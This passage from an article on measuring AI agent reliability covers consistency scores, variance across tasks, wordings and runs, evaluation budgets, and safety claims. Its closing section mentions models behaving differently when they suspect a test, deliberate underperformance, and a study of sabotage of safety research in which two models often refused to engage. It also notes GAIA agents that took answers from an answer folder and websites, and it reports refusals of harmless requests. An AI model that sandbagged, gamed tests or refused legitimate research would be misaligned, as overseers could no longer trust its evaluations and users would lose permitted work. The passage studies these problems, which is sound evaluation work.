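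Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy over two years of model releases. Most agents coped well with faults and format changes. Paraphrases did little harm on τ-bench but markedly lowered several models' accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because τ-bench leaves an agent few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while on GAIA it can lead to a completely different web search.

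The team publishes its results on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. In late November 2026, it listed 15 agents with these ranges:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Similarity of action types between runs | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Similarity of action order between runs | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
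| Robustness to format changes | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to paraphrases | 0.76 | 0.96 |

The newest models on the tracker, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from April and May 2026. On GAIA, both were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The tracker does not yet cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra.

The latest update also fixed flaws in the GAIA scaffold. Agents had access to a folder containing the correct answers, and many went straight to websites where the answers were available. Every task with an Excel file failed because a software component was missing, and these failures would have raised the consistency score.

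### A corrected consistency score

Outcome consistency is supposed to be 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails on a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Early versions of the paper calculated it in a way that did not work. Princeton's *Methodology* page gave the formula in March 2026:

consistency = 1 − s² / [p̂(1 − p̂)]

Here p̂ is the observed success rate on a task and s² is the sample variance of its results. (The page adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The denominator was meant to separate consistency from capability by comparing the variance with the largest possible at that success rate. But pass-or-fail results with a given success rate have only one possible variance. Whenever K runs don't all agree, s² is K/(K − 1) times the denominator, so the formula gives a negative number, which the software replaced with zero.

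The score was therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. That share falls as an evaluator adds runs, because each extra run may produce a different result. If an agent has a 95% chance of success on every task, all runs agree on 77% of tasks with five runs and 36% with 20.

Four readers noticed the error, and the final paper uses a different formula:

consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

Princeton explains the correction as a switch from one estimate of variance to another. That alone would not have been enough, since the ratio would still have been 1 whenever the runs disagreed. The decisive change is the new denominator, 0.25, which is the largest variance that any pass-or-fail result can have. For the agent with a 95% success probability, the two formulas give these average scores:

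| Runs per task | Old formula | New formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.81 |

The new score still falls slightly as runs are added, because variance measured from only a few runs is lower than the true variance. The Princeton team prefers to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate the variance across all possible runs. That is reasonable when every agent gets five runs, but anyone comparing scores based on different numbers of runs should first multiply the difference between 1 and each score by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs behind that score.

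With this correction, the shortfall equals four times the variance within tasks, so the score connects easily to the variance components described earlier. It also means that the score still depends on capability, because an agent with accuracy a cannot score below (2a − 1)² on average. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.44 at 16.7%. On the tracker, the least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 71.1% accuracy has 0.71. The lowest consistency belongs to an agent with 50.3% accuracy. These differences partly reflect reliability and partly result from the score's dependence on accuracy.

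The sources of variation between repeated runs also differ by model. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, to make results reproducible and exclude sampling randomness, but ran reasoning models at their providers' default settings. Variation between runs of a non-reasoning model therefore comes from the servers, the live web pages in GAIA and the simulated customers in τ-bench, while for a reasoning model it can also come from sampling. This could partly explain why reasoning models were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues warn that setting the temperature to zero may overstate reliability in practice, since some agents need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy.

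### How the paraphrase score hides changes

Rabanser and colleagues define prompt robustness as an agent's accuracy with paraphrased prompts divided by its accuracy with the original wording, capped at 1. They use a ratio so that the score reflects relative losses rather than the agent's baseline accuracy. The cap keeps all their scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means that paraphrasing did not reduce accuracy.

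Like other comparisons of averages, this ratio misses changes that cancel out. If an agent solved 13 of the 26 τ-bench tasks with the original wording and only the other 13 with paraphrases, it would still score a perfect 1.

The maximum of 1 creates the opposite problem, because it can show a loss where there is none. Suppose paraphrasing has no effect on an agent that solves half of the 26 tasks on average, and the variance within tasks is 0.1. With five runs per task in each condition, the ratio varies around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. The software lowers ratios above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged, so the average score is about 0.97. On the 165 GAIA tasks, it would be about 0.99. For an agent that solves one task in six on τ-bench, with a variance of 0.05 within tasks, it would be about 0.93. The effect is too small to explain the lowest scores on the tracker,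 but differences of a few hundredths near the top could be noise.

Some paraphrases also make a task easier. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A sample paraphrase mentions that the tower is in France and asks for the population of Paris. Both questions have the same answer, but with the paraphrase the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Gains from such paraphrases can hide losses on other tasks.

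Five repeats and five paraphrases of every task are enough for a better analysis. An evaluator could compare each task's success rate under the two conditions with the Wilcoxon test, or check whether results agree less often across paraphrases than across repeats.

### Two runs per condition

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined repeated runs, altered instructions and tool faults in one experiment. Two models, each in two scaffolds, attempted 20 office and shopping tasks at three levels of change to the instructions, with and without faults. Each combination had two runs. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original instructions to 88.1% at the highest level of change.

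These percentages correspond to 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs, a difference of 14. That is more than chance would usually produce if all the runs were independent, but there were only 20 tasks, and each accounts for eight of the 160 runs. Bad new wordings for two tasks could cause the whole drop.

The drop also reflects more than sensitivity to wording, because the highest level of change includes irrelevant information and corrections partway through the task as well as paraphrases. An agent that handles paraphrases perfectly could still struggle when a customer changes their mind.

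*ReliabilityBench* reports that the simpler of its two scaffolds, ReAct, is more robust than Reflexion, which has the model reflect on its mistakes. With the original instructions, Gemini succeeded in 97.5% of runs in ReAct and 96.3% in Reflexion. Each figure covers 80 runs, so the gap is one run. With the most heavily changed instructions, the gap is three runs. Gupta acknowledges the small scale and suggests four or eight runs per condition for future work.

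### Comparing whole trajectories

Success rates don't measure how an agent reaches its result. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes two statistical tests based on a kernel, a function that rates how similar two results or trajectories are, where identical ones score 1.

The test for results takes runs with the original prompt and altered versions of it, averages the similarity of all pairs, and checks whether the average is significantly below 1. The average is 1 only if every pair matches, so an agent that succeeds in 99% of runs under every wording would fail the test, given enough tasks. A significant result therefore does not show that the wording made any difference.

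The test for trajectories does have a repeat baseline. It needs at least two runs with the original prompt and two with the altered one, and calculates:

similarity among original runs + similarity among altered runs − 2 × similarity between the two groups

If the alteration has no effect, this quantity is zero on average, however much the agent varies from run to run. In the simplest case, the kernel is 1 if two runs have the same outcome and 0 if they don't. If the success probabilities are p and q, the result is 2(p − q)², twice the gap that *JudgeSense* measures. A kernel that compares lists of actions extends the same idea to the agent's whole path.

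Raj and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2, each in a different scaffold, and ran every prompt three times. When they reworded the prompts, agreement between results stayed fairly high, mostly between 0.75 and 0.90. Changes to the environment often did more harm. On a benchmark of function calls, switching the format from JSON to XML cut Kimi K2's accuracy to 0.1% because the model kept writing faulty XML. It could make the same calls in JSON, so this was not a capability limit. The failure resembles task C in the four-task example, except that the format changed instead of the wording.

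In another test, agents had to fetch a description of a software bug from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Kimi K2's accuracy was 25%. Its runs used similar kinds of actions (0.93) but in different orders (0.55), and Raj and colleagues infer that the agent struggles to sequence its actions when it receives information in a new way. But Rabanser and colleagues found that the order of actions varies more than the choice of actions even when nothing changes between runs. The order score is therefore evidence about the new set-up only to the extent that it is lower than the score for repeated runs of the original set-up.

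### Instructions that change the effort but not the result

Two runs can both succeed and still differ greatly in cost. Weinberger and Hozez (2026) studied this in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, using 4,644 runs on 24 small programming tasks. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before seeing any results, which makes it harder to pick out a comparison afterwards that looks good only by chance.

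The main prompts for each task had the same goal, acceptance criteria and test command, but most added an instruction about how to work. Weinberger and Hozez divided the amount of reasoning in each run by the median for the plain prompt with the same model, scaffold and task:

| Added instruction | Reasoning compared with the plain prompt |
|---|---|
| Develop several approaches and implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times |
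| Think deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| Be very certain | 1.3 to 1.9 times |
| Repeat the task description | About the same |

The result for the repeated description suggests that a prompt's instructions matter, not its length. The prompts are not strict paraphrases of each other, since comparing several approaches is extra work even if the finished program should be the same. The figures apply to the exact instructions tested, and Weinberger and Hozez treat the effect of rewording them as a separate question.

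Asking for several approaches did not improve success. Agents succeeded in 96.5% of runs with the plain prompt and 95.2% with the longer instruction. When the two prompts gave different results for the same task, model and scaffold, the plain one did better in 26 cases and worse in 13. McNemar's statistic is 4.3, just above the threshold for significance at the 5% level, but the cases are not independent because the same 24 tasks recur throughout. Success rates were also already so high that no prompt could have raised them much.

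Asking for several approaches initially seemed to raise success by 4.8 percentage points on hard combinations of task and model. The gain shrank to 0.4 points when Weinberger and Hozez used one part of the data to identify the hard combinations and the rest to measure the effect. Some combinations had looked hard only because a few runs failed by chance. These tend to do better when rerun with any prompt, so an evaluator who selects tasks by their failures and then tests a new wording on them is likely to see an improvement even if the wording has no effect.

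The scaffold affected cost more than the prompt did. With the same model, task and prompt, each success cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code as in a simpler scaffold called PI.DEV, at similar success rates. Some prompts also worked differently in the two scaffolds. Stating only the goal reduced reasoning in Claude Code, but in PI.DEV it made the results harder to verify. The effect of a prompt's wording in one scaffold may therefore not carry over to another, as *JudgeSense* also found for a language-model judge.

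Telling agents to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop did no harm on well-specified tasks. But on a task with an ambiguous description, three of five runs with this instruction failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five with the plain prompt. A split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in six, but Weinberger and Hozez traced the failures to a specific cause, which was that the agents had not consulted a project file that spelled out the missing requirements.

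## Choosing how many tasks, wordings and runs to test

With a fixed budget, an evaluator can spend each run on a new task, a new wording of a task already in the test, or a repeat of an identical request. The best mix depends on the question the score has to answer, because the question determines which variation counts as error:

| Question | Variation that counts as error |
|---|---|
| How well does the agent do on these tasks, with these wordings? | Between runs |
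| How well does it do on these tasks when users phrase them differently? | Between wordings and runs |
| How well will it do on new tasks of the same kind? | Between tasks, wordings and runs |
| Is one agent better than another? | Whatever affects the two agents differently |

The first question applies to a company that sends an agent the same 50 requests every month through its own software, and the third applies to a company that wants to know how an agent will handle next year's customer requests.

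### The precision of an average score

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation of the scores an evaluator would get by repeating the whole test many times with newly drawn tasks, wordings and runs. In a large test, the true average lies within about two standard errors of the score 95% of the time.

Suppose an evaluator draws T tasks at random, uses W wordings of each, and runs every wording R times. If the variance components for tasks, wordings and runs are σ_T², σ_W² and σ_R², the variance of the average score is:

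Var = σ_T² / T + σ_W² / (TW) + σ_R² / (TWR)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Adding tasks shrinks all three terms, adding wordings shrinks the last two, and adding runs shrinks only the last.

The agent in the earlier four-task example had components of 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625. With those values, 1,200 runs give these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Design | New tasks | Same tasks, new wordings | Same tasks and wordings |
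|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 wording, 12 runs | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 tasks, 12 wordings, 1 run | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,200 tasks, 1 wording, 1 run | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

An estimate of an agent's performance on new tasks is about three times as precise with 1,200 tasks run once each as with 100 tasks run 12 times each. If only 100 tasks are available, it is better to run each task under 12 wordings than to repeat one wording 12 times, because averaging over the wordings reduces the error from both the choice of wording and sampling randomness.

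The last column shows how misleading an interval based only on reruns can be. In the first design, it would be six times too narrow for a claim about new tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* finds this problem on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals reflect only reruns of those tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals include variation between tasks and scaffolds, they overlap for all 16 pairs. The published intervals suit the first question, but leaderboard readers usually care about the third.

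Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, measured the value of extra tasks directly. Their agents searched the web four times, and a model then answered a question from five of the documents. They compared two ways of planning the searches, using about 34 million tokens for each of three designs. The standard errors are for the difference between the two search methods, on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer:

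| Questions | Search runs per question | Answers per search run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

Testing more questions gave the most precise result for the same number of tokens. But that design needed 5,435 search requests, compared with 2,128 for the last design. Once search fees are included, the data are not enough to tell which of the two gives more precision for the money.

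### Templates and judges that every task shares

The formula assumes that the evaluator chooses wordings separately for each task. Many benchmarks instead insert every task into one template, with the same instructions and answer format. If that template raises or lowers the average score, more tasks will not cancel the effect. With V templates, the variance needs another term:

σ_V² / V

Suppose average scores under different templates have a standard deviation of 4 points, in addition to the components above. With one template, the standard error for 1,200 tasks rises from 1.4 to 4.3 points, and even a million tasks could not bring it below 4. Splitting the 1,200 tasks evenly among 12 templates would reduce the standard error to 1.8 points without extra runs.

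Messing used data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, to show that collecting more data with only one judge and one prompt can make confidence intervals misleading. Language-model judges rated the same responses, and he calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt. The intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed them around the average for that one judge and prompt.

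A judge that favours particular agents causes a similar problem. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 judgements and measured reliability as the share of variance in the agents' scores that reflects real differences between them. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability approaches:

variance between agents / (variance between agents + variance from the judge favouring particular agents)

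For MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, this limit was 0.60 across a panel of nine judges that rated responses from 0 to 5. It was 0.798 across the six current models on the panel, so a single judge still could not reach the conventional target of 0.8. Five judges could reach it with only 30 questions.

Asking judges to pick the better of two responses, instead of giving a score, raised the limit to 0.986. That test covered only 11 systems and four judges, but the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.934, was well above both limits for MT-Bench. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so evaluators should present each pair in both orders.

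### Tasks from the same source

Tasks that resemble each other add less information than their number suggests. If tasks come in groups of m, and ρ is the intraclass correlation between tasks in a group, the variance of the average is roughly this many times larger than with unrelated tasks:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied school mathematics problems made by filling a fixed pattern with different names and numbers. The average score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different pattern, and 9.2 points when ten patterns supplied ten problems each. Standard 95% intervals, which don't account for the grouping, contained the true score only 51% of the time.

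The effect is smaller for software bugs. On SWE-Bench-Verified, which draws its tasks from 12 projects, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu could predict this loss of precision for a typical new agent from the public results of ten earlier agents, and the results of three were nearly enough.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

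### What repeated runs can gain

Repeated runs of one task also form a group. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each model five times on each problem with each of two prompts. This gave 15,840 runs, or 495 for each combination of model and prompt.

Calculating one interval from all 495 runs as if they were independent gives the wrong width. For GPT-4.1, which passed 59.6% of runs with the more detailed prompt, the interval should be 18.2 points wide for a claim about new problems and 4.1 points wide for a claim about these 99 problems, but the pooled calculation gives 8.6 points. Across the models, the pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should be for new problems and twice as wide as it should be for the existing ones.

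Zhou and colleagues also calculated how much an unlimited number of repeats could reduce the variance of a score. The largest possible reduction is by a factor of:

1 + variance between runs / variance between problems

The median was 1.34, and the models ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. Since the standard error is the square root of the variance, even unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by only 14% at the median and 23% at most. The four-task agent's limit under a single wording is close to the median, at 0.25 / 0.1875 = 1.33.

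The gain is small because about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. It would be larger on a benchmark with more tasks of intermediate difficulty. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and repeats can cut the variance to a third. Agents may also gain more than models that write a single program. For DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, variation within tasks made up about half of the total, so repeats could narrow its interval by nearly 30%.

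Repeats become more attractive when new tasks are expensive. With one wording per problem, Zhou and colleagues calculate the most efficient number of runs as:

R = √[(variance between runs / variance between problems) × (cost of a problem / cost of a run)]

On their benchmark, running each problem more than once becomes worthwhile when writing and checking a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run. Five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much. The exact number of runs matters little, since five would still give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best design if problems cost ten times more than that.

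### Comparing two agents

When two agents attempt the same tasks, hard tasks usually lower both scores, so subtracting one agent's score from the other's on each task removes much of the variation between tasks. A paired comparison calculates the standard error from these differences. Subtraction does not cancel the variation between runs, because each agent's scores vary randomly and independently of the other's.

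Suppose each agent has a variance of 0.15 between tasks and 0.05 between runs, and their success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9 across tasks:

| | One agent's score | Difference between the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between tasks | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Variance between runs | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Largest reduction in variance from repeats | 1.3 times | 4.3 times |

The variance between tasks in the second column is 0.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.03. Repeated runs would make the comparison between the agents about twice as precise, but would only slightly improve the precision of each agent's own score.

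This is why Zhou and colleagues can find that repeats gain little while Wang finds that they often gain a lot. Wang analysed many pairs of models and found that, in a paired comparison, noise between runs usually exceeds noise between tasks. For a model with 50% accuracy on the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, he gives these approximate figures, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Standard error | Smallest significant difference |
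|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many runs | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many runs | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

The two sets of results are compatible even in size. If two agents have the same variance components, noise between runs exceeds noise between tasks in a paired comparison whenever:

variance between runs / variance between tasks > 1 − correlation

With the median ratio of 0.34 from the study by Zhou and colleagues, this happens when the correlation is above 0.66. Models with similar overall accuracy could well have a correlation that high, since Wang finds that they tend to do well on the same questions.

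Temperature also explains part of the contrast. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that noise between tasks was larger at 0.2 and noise between runs was larger at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same.

Paired comparisons do not always give a clear answer. Zhou and colleagues used them with five runs per problem and still could not distinguish between the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs. Some of those models may be about equally good.

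An evaluator can estimate in advance how many tasks a comparison needs. Miller gives a formula that, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, comes to:

T = 7.85 × [variance of the difference between tasks + (run variance of A + run variance of B) / R] / d²

In his example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions when results don't vary between runs. He uses a task variance of 1/9, but his earlier assumptions imply 1/12, which would lower the number to about 730. By the corrected figures, with 198 questions and realistic noise between runs, increasing the runs from one to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.

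For quick checks with one run per task, Wang suggests using √[p(1 − p) / T] as the standard error of a paired difference, where p is the accuracy and T is the number of tasks. At 50% accuracy on 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.4 points could easily be luck.

### Why lowering the temperature does not replace repeats

Setting the temperature to zero can turn variation between runs into variation between tasks, much as it created wording sensitivity in an earlier example. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with success probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 between runs of the same question. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets half the questions right on every run and the other half wrong. The variance between questions rises to 1/4,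 which was the total before, and repeated runs can no longer reduce any of it.

Ning and colleagues found something similar with agents that answered from fixed sets of documents. Setting the temperature to zero reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison hardly changed (2.38 points at zero and 2.36 at 0.7).

Changing the temperature can also shift the average score, as it did for DeepSWE-preview. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) compared scores at temperature zero with averages over 50 samples at 0.7. With sampling, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 24.8% to 29.0% on MuSR, a multi-step reasoning test, but fell from 74.5% to 71.1% on IFEval, an instruction-following test. Evaluators should therefore test at the temperature that users will have.

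### From a pilot to a budget

A small pilot can show how to divide the testing budget among tasks, wordings and runs. It should include several wordings of each task and at least two runs of each wording, to separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs.

Suppose a pilot has 50 tasks, four wordings of each and two runs of each wording, or 400 runs in all. The evaluator can estimate the components in three steps:

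1. For each wording, calculate the variance between its runs, dividing by R − 1, and average over all wordings. This estimates the run component.
2. For each task, calculate the variance between the wordings' mean scores, dividing by W − 1. Average over tasks and subtract the run component divided by R. This estimates the wording component.
3. Calculate the variance between the tasks' mean scores, dividing by T − 1. Subtract the average from step 2, before its own subtraction, divided by W. This estimates the task component.

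For an agent like the one in the four-task example, the expected results are:

| Component | Observed variance | Subtract | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Wordings | 0.0938 | 0.0625 / 2 | 0.0625 |
| Tasks | 0.1484 | 0.0938 / 4 | 0.125 |

In one of Wang's tests, with five answers per question, estimates of the task component were typically off by 70% when the noise between runs wasn't subtracted, even with 2,000 questions. Calculating the run component task by task is much more accurate than comparing the total scores of a few complete runs. With 100 tasks, five runs and a 50% success probability on each task, the typical error is about 3% with the first method and 70% with the second.

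Repeats must also be new runs. Anand found that a service between the evaluator and the judge models had returned stored copies of earlier responses for 99.8% of the repeats, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

A pilot with two runs gives only a rough estimate of how much each source contributes to the variance. When Ning and colleagues increased the number of search runs from two to five on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance due to questions fell from 69.5% to 31.6%, while the share due to search runs rose from 16.5% to 55.0%. If a decision depends on the exact shares, the pilot needs more runs.

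A pilot can also expose faulty tasks. Zhang and colleagues looked for GSM8K questions on which a model was almost always marked wrong but kept giving much the same answer. Eight of the 18 they found were ambiguous or had a wrong reference answer.

The estimates then go into the precision formula. If new tasks are free, the best design for predicting performance on new tasks is one run of each. For the example agent, a standard error of 2 points takes 0.25 / 0.02², or 625 tasks. If tasks are expensive but rewording them is cheap, the evaluator should use several wordings with one run each. The best number is:

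W = √[((σ_W² + σ_R²) / σ_T²) × (cost of a task / cost of a run)]

For the example agent, the ratio of variances is 1. If preparing a task costs as much as nine runs, it is best to use three wordings per task. The main test can still repeat a small share of its requests to check the run component.

When the score only needs to describe the existing tasks and wordings, extra runs are most useful on tasks with success probabilities near 50%. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) starts with the same number of runs on every task, then assigns more to those that seem noisiest. A crude version of this method can distort the score. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success on every task, and only tasks with one success in two pilot runs get many more runs. Its final score will be about 10%, because most tasks will fail both pilot runs and keep a score of zero. To avoid this, the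 evaluator can use the pilot runs only to decide how many new runs each task gets, give every task at least some, and calculate the score from the new runs alone.

Small tests also need different intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) warn that the usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty badly with fewer than a few hundred tasks. If an agent solves all ten tasks in a test, these formulas give a standard error of zero, yet its true success rate on such tasks could be as low as 74%.

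### What to report

In Anand's audit of papers that compare systems using a language-model judge, only about one in five stated whether the evaluation had been repeated. A useful report on an agent's reliability includes:

- the question that the score answers, and whether its interval allows for new tasks, new wordings or only new runs;
- the number of tasks, wordings per task and runs per wording, and how many separate sources the tasks come from;
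- the result of every run, or at least the variance components before averaging;
- the model version, scaffold, tools, reasoning effort, and limits on time and tokens;
- the temperature and other sampling settings, and whether the service actually applied them;
- the serving setup, including the provider, dates, caching and, where known, the hardware, number format and batching method;
- the origin of the wordings, including who or what wrote them, how the evaluator checked that they were equivalent, and whether tasks shared a template;
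- the grader, including any judge models and their instructions, and the treatment of timeouts, unreadable answers and excluded tasks;
- for a comparison of agents, the paired difference and its standard error.

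## What each source of variation means for safety claims

Safety claims about AI systems usually take one of three forms: a harmful behaviour is rare, the system does not do it, or the system is unable to do it. They need different evidence and can fail for different reasons:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| "This behaviour is rare" | A failure rate measured over wordings and situations like those in real use | Too few wordings, or a change in how people use the system |
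| "The system does not do it" | No failures in many varied situations, including ones the model can't tell from real use | An untested wording, a rare random failure, or a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test |
| "The system is unable to do it" | No success despite a serious search for the best wording, scaffold and settings | A better wording or scaffold, a lucky run, or deliberate underperformance |

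Even a modest claim like "no failures in 1,000 runs under these conditions" depends on which runs are counted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to engage with the research. A run in which a model refuses to start is weak evidence about what it would do if it took part.

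### Two agents that each fail 2% of the time

Suppose two agents each take a harmful action on 2% of requests. Agent R fails with 2% probability on each run, whatever the wording. Agent W always fails on one wording in 50 and never on the others. An evaluator picks 30 wordings at random and runs each one 100 times.

Agent R will fail about 60 times in the 3,000 runs, and the chance that it never fails is practically zero. Agent W will fail only if the 30 wordings include a bad one. The chance that they don't is:

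0.98^30 ≈ 0.55

More than half the time, the evaluator will see 3,000 successes from an agent that fails on 2% of requests. Applying the 3/n rule to all 3,000 runs would give an upper bound of 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate. But Agent W gives the same result on all 100 runs of a given wording, so the test contains only 30 independent observations, and the correct upper bound on the share of bad wordings is 9.5%.

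The same number of runs works much better with more wordings:

| Design | Chance of missing Agent R | Chance of missing Agent W |
|---|---|---|
| 30 wordings, 100 runs each | Practically 0 | 55% |
| 150 wordings, 20 runs each | Practically 0 | 5% |
| 300 wordings, 10 runs each | Practically 0 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 wordings, 1 run each | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

With 3,000 wordings, each agent fails about 60 times, so their results look alike. Rerunning the failed wordings a few times distinguishes the agents, because Agent R will rarely fail again and Agent W always will. This assumes that the wordings come from the same population as real requests. If a language model writes them all in one tidy style, the wordings that make Agent W fail may never appear.

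### How failures add up and strike together

Repeated use raises the chance of at least one failure, even if each use is very safe, just as retries raise the chance of at least one success. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that produces a harmful output once in a million queries and receives a million queries a day. It would produce one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one is 63% on any given day and 99.9% over a week.

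Failures tied to wording have the same average but arrive very differently:

| Situation | Agent R | Agent W |
|---|---|---|
| A user makes 50 requests in 50 different wordings | 64% chance of at least one failure | 64% |
| A user makes 50 requests in the same wording | 64% | 2% |
| A company sends 10,000 requests through one template | About 200 failures | 98% chance of none, 2% chance of 10,000 |
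| An agent and a second copy both fail on the same request | 0.04% | 2% |

A company that uses Agent R can plan for about 200 failures and hire enough people to catch them. With Agent W, it will probably see no failures until somebody edits the template and every request fails. The last row matters for safety systems that use one copy of a model to check another. A second copy cuts the risk from random failures by a factor of 50, but it doesn't reduce the risk from failures tied to wording unless it receives the request in different words.

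### Refusals that flip

Most safety benchmarks send a model each harmful request once and record whether it refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how stable that result is. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds at each. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of requests that received more than one label:

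| Model | Five seeds, temperature 0 | Five seeds, temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Some of the flips come from the boundary between refusing and partly complying. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The judge also added noise. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same text five times at temperature zero, but the judge labeled that text inconsistently for nine of those requests.

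Flips were most common where the rules are unclear. In a closer study of Llama, a request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs had the same label. 89% of the requests about copyright were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

Larsen also asked how many runs an evaluator needs. At a temperature of 1, a single run of Llama matched the majority label of five runs 90.3% of the time, and three runs matched it 94.8% of the time. Matching the majority label is a sensible target for deciding what a model usually does, but a claim that harmful answers are rare depends on the less common results, which the label leaves out. For example, a request that gets 17 refusals and three harmful answers has the majority label "refuse".

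Angell and colleagues looked much further into the tail. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models, once at temperature zero and then 10,000 times at a temperature of 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one run | At least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

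A judge's rare mistakes also add up over so many runs, so some of these cases may be false alarms. Olmo's figure shows that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of its safe answers, but the judge may have made such mistakes more often on other models. The number of runs affected which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more after 1,000 runs of each request.

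Wording had an even larger effect. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each version. For one request, Phi-4's probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. The average over the 25 rewrites was therefore at least 0.76%, thousands of times the figure for the original. This is one of the more extreme examples, but changes of several orders of magnitude were common.

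Even small changes in grammar or vocabulary can affect whether a model refuses a request. In *Mood Matters* (2026), refusal rates for harmful requests were highest when the request was a command (100%) or a statement (98%). Those two forms also had the highest refusal rates for harmless requests (25% and 30%). A benchmark that phrases every harmful request as a command could therefore overstate how reliably a model recognises harm. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) traces some refusals of harmless requests to a single word and recommends that safety tests control for vocabulary.

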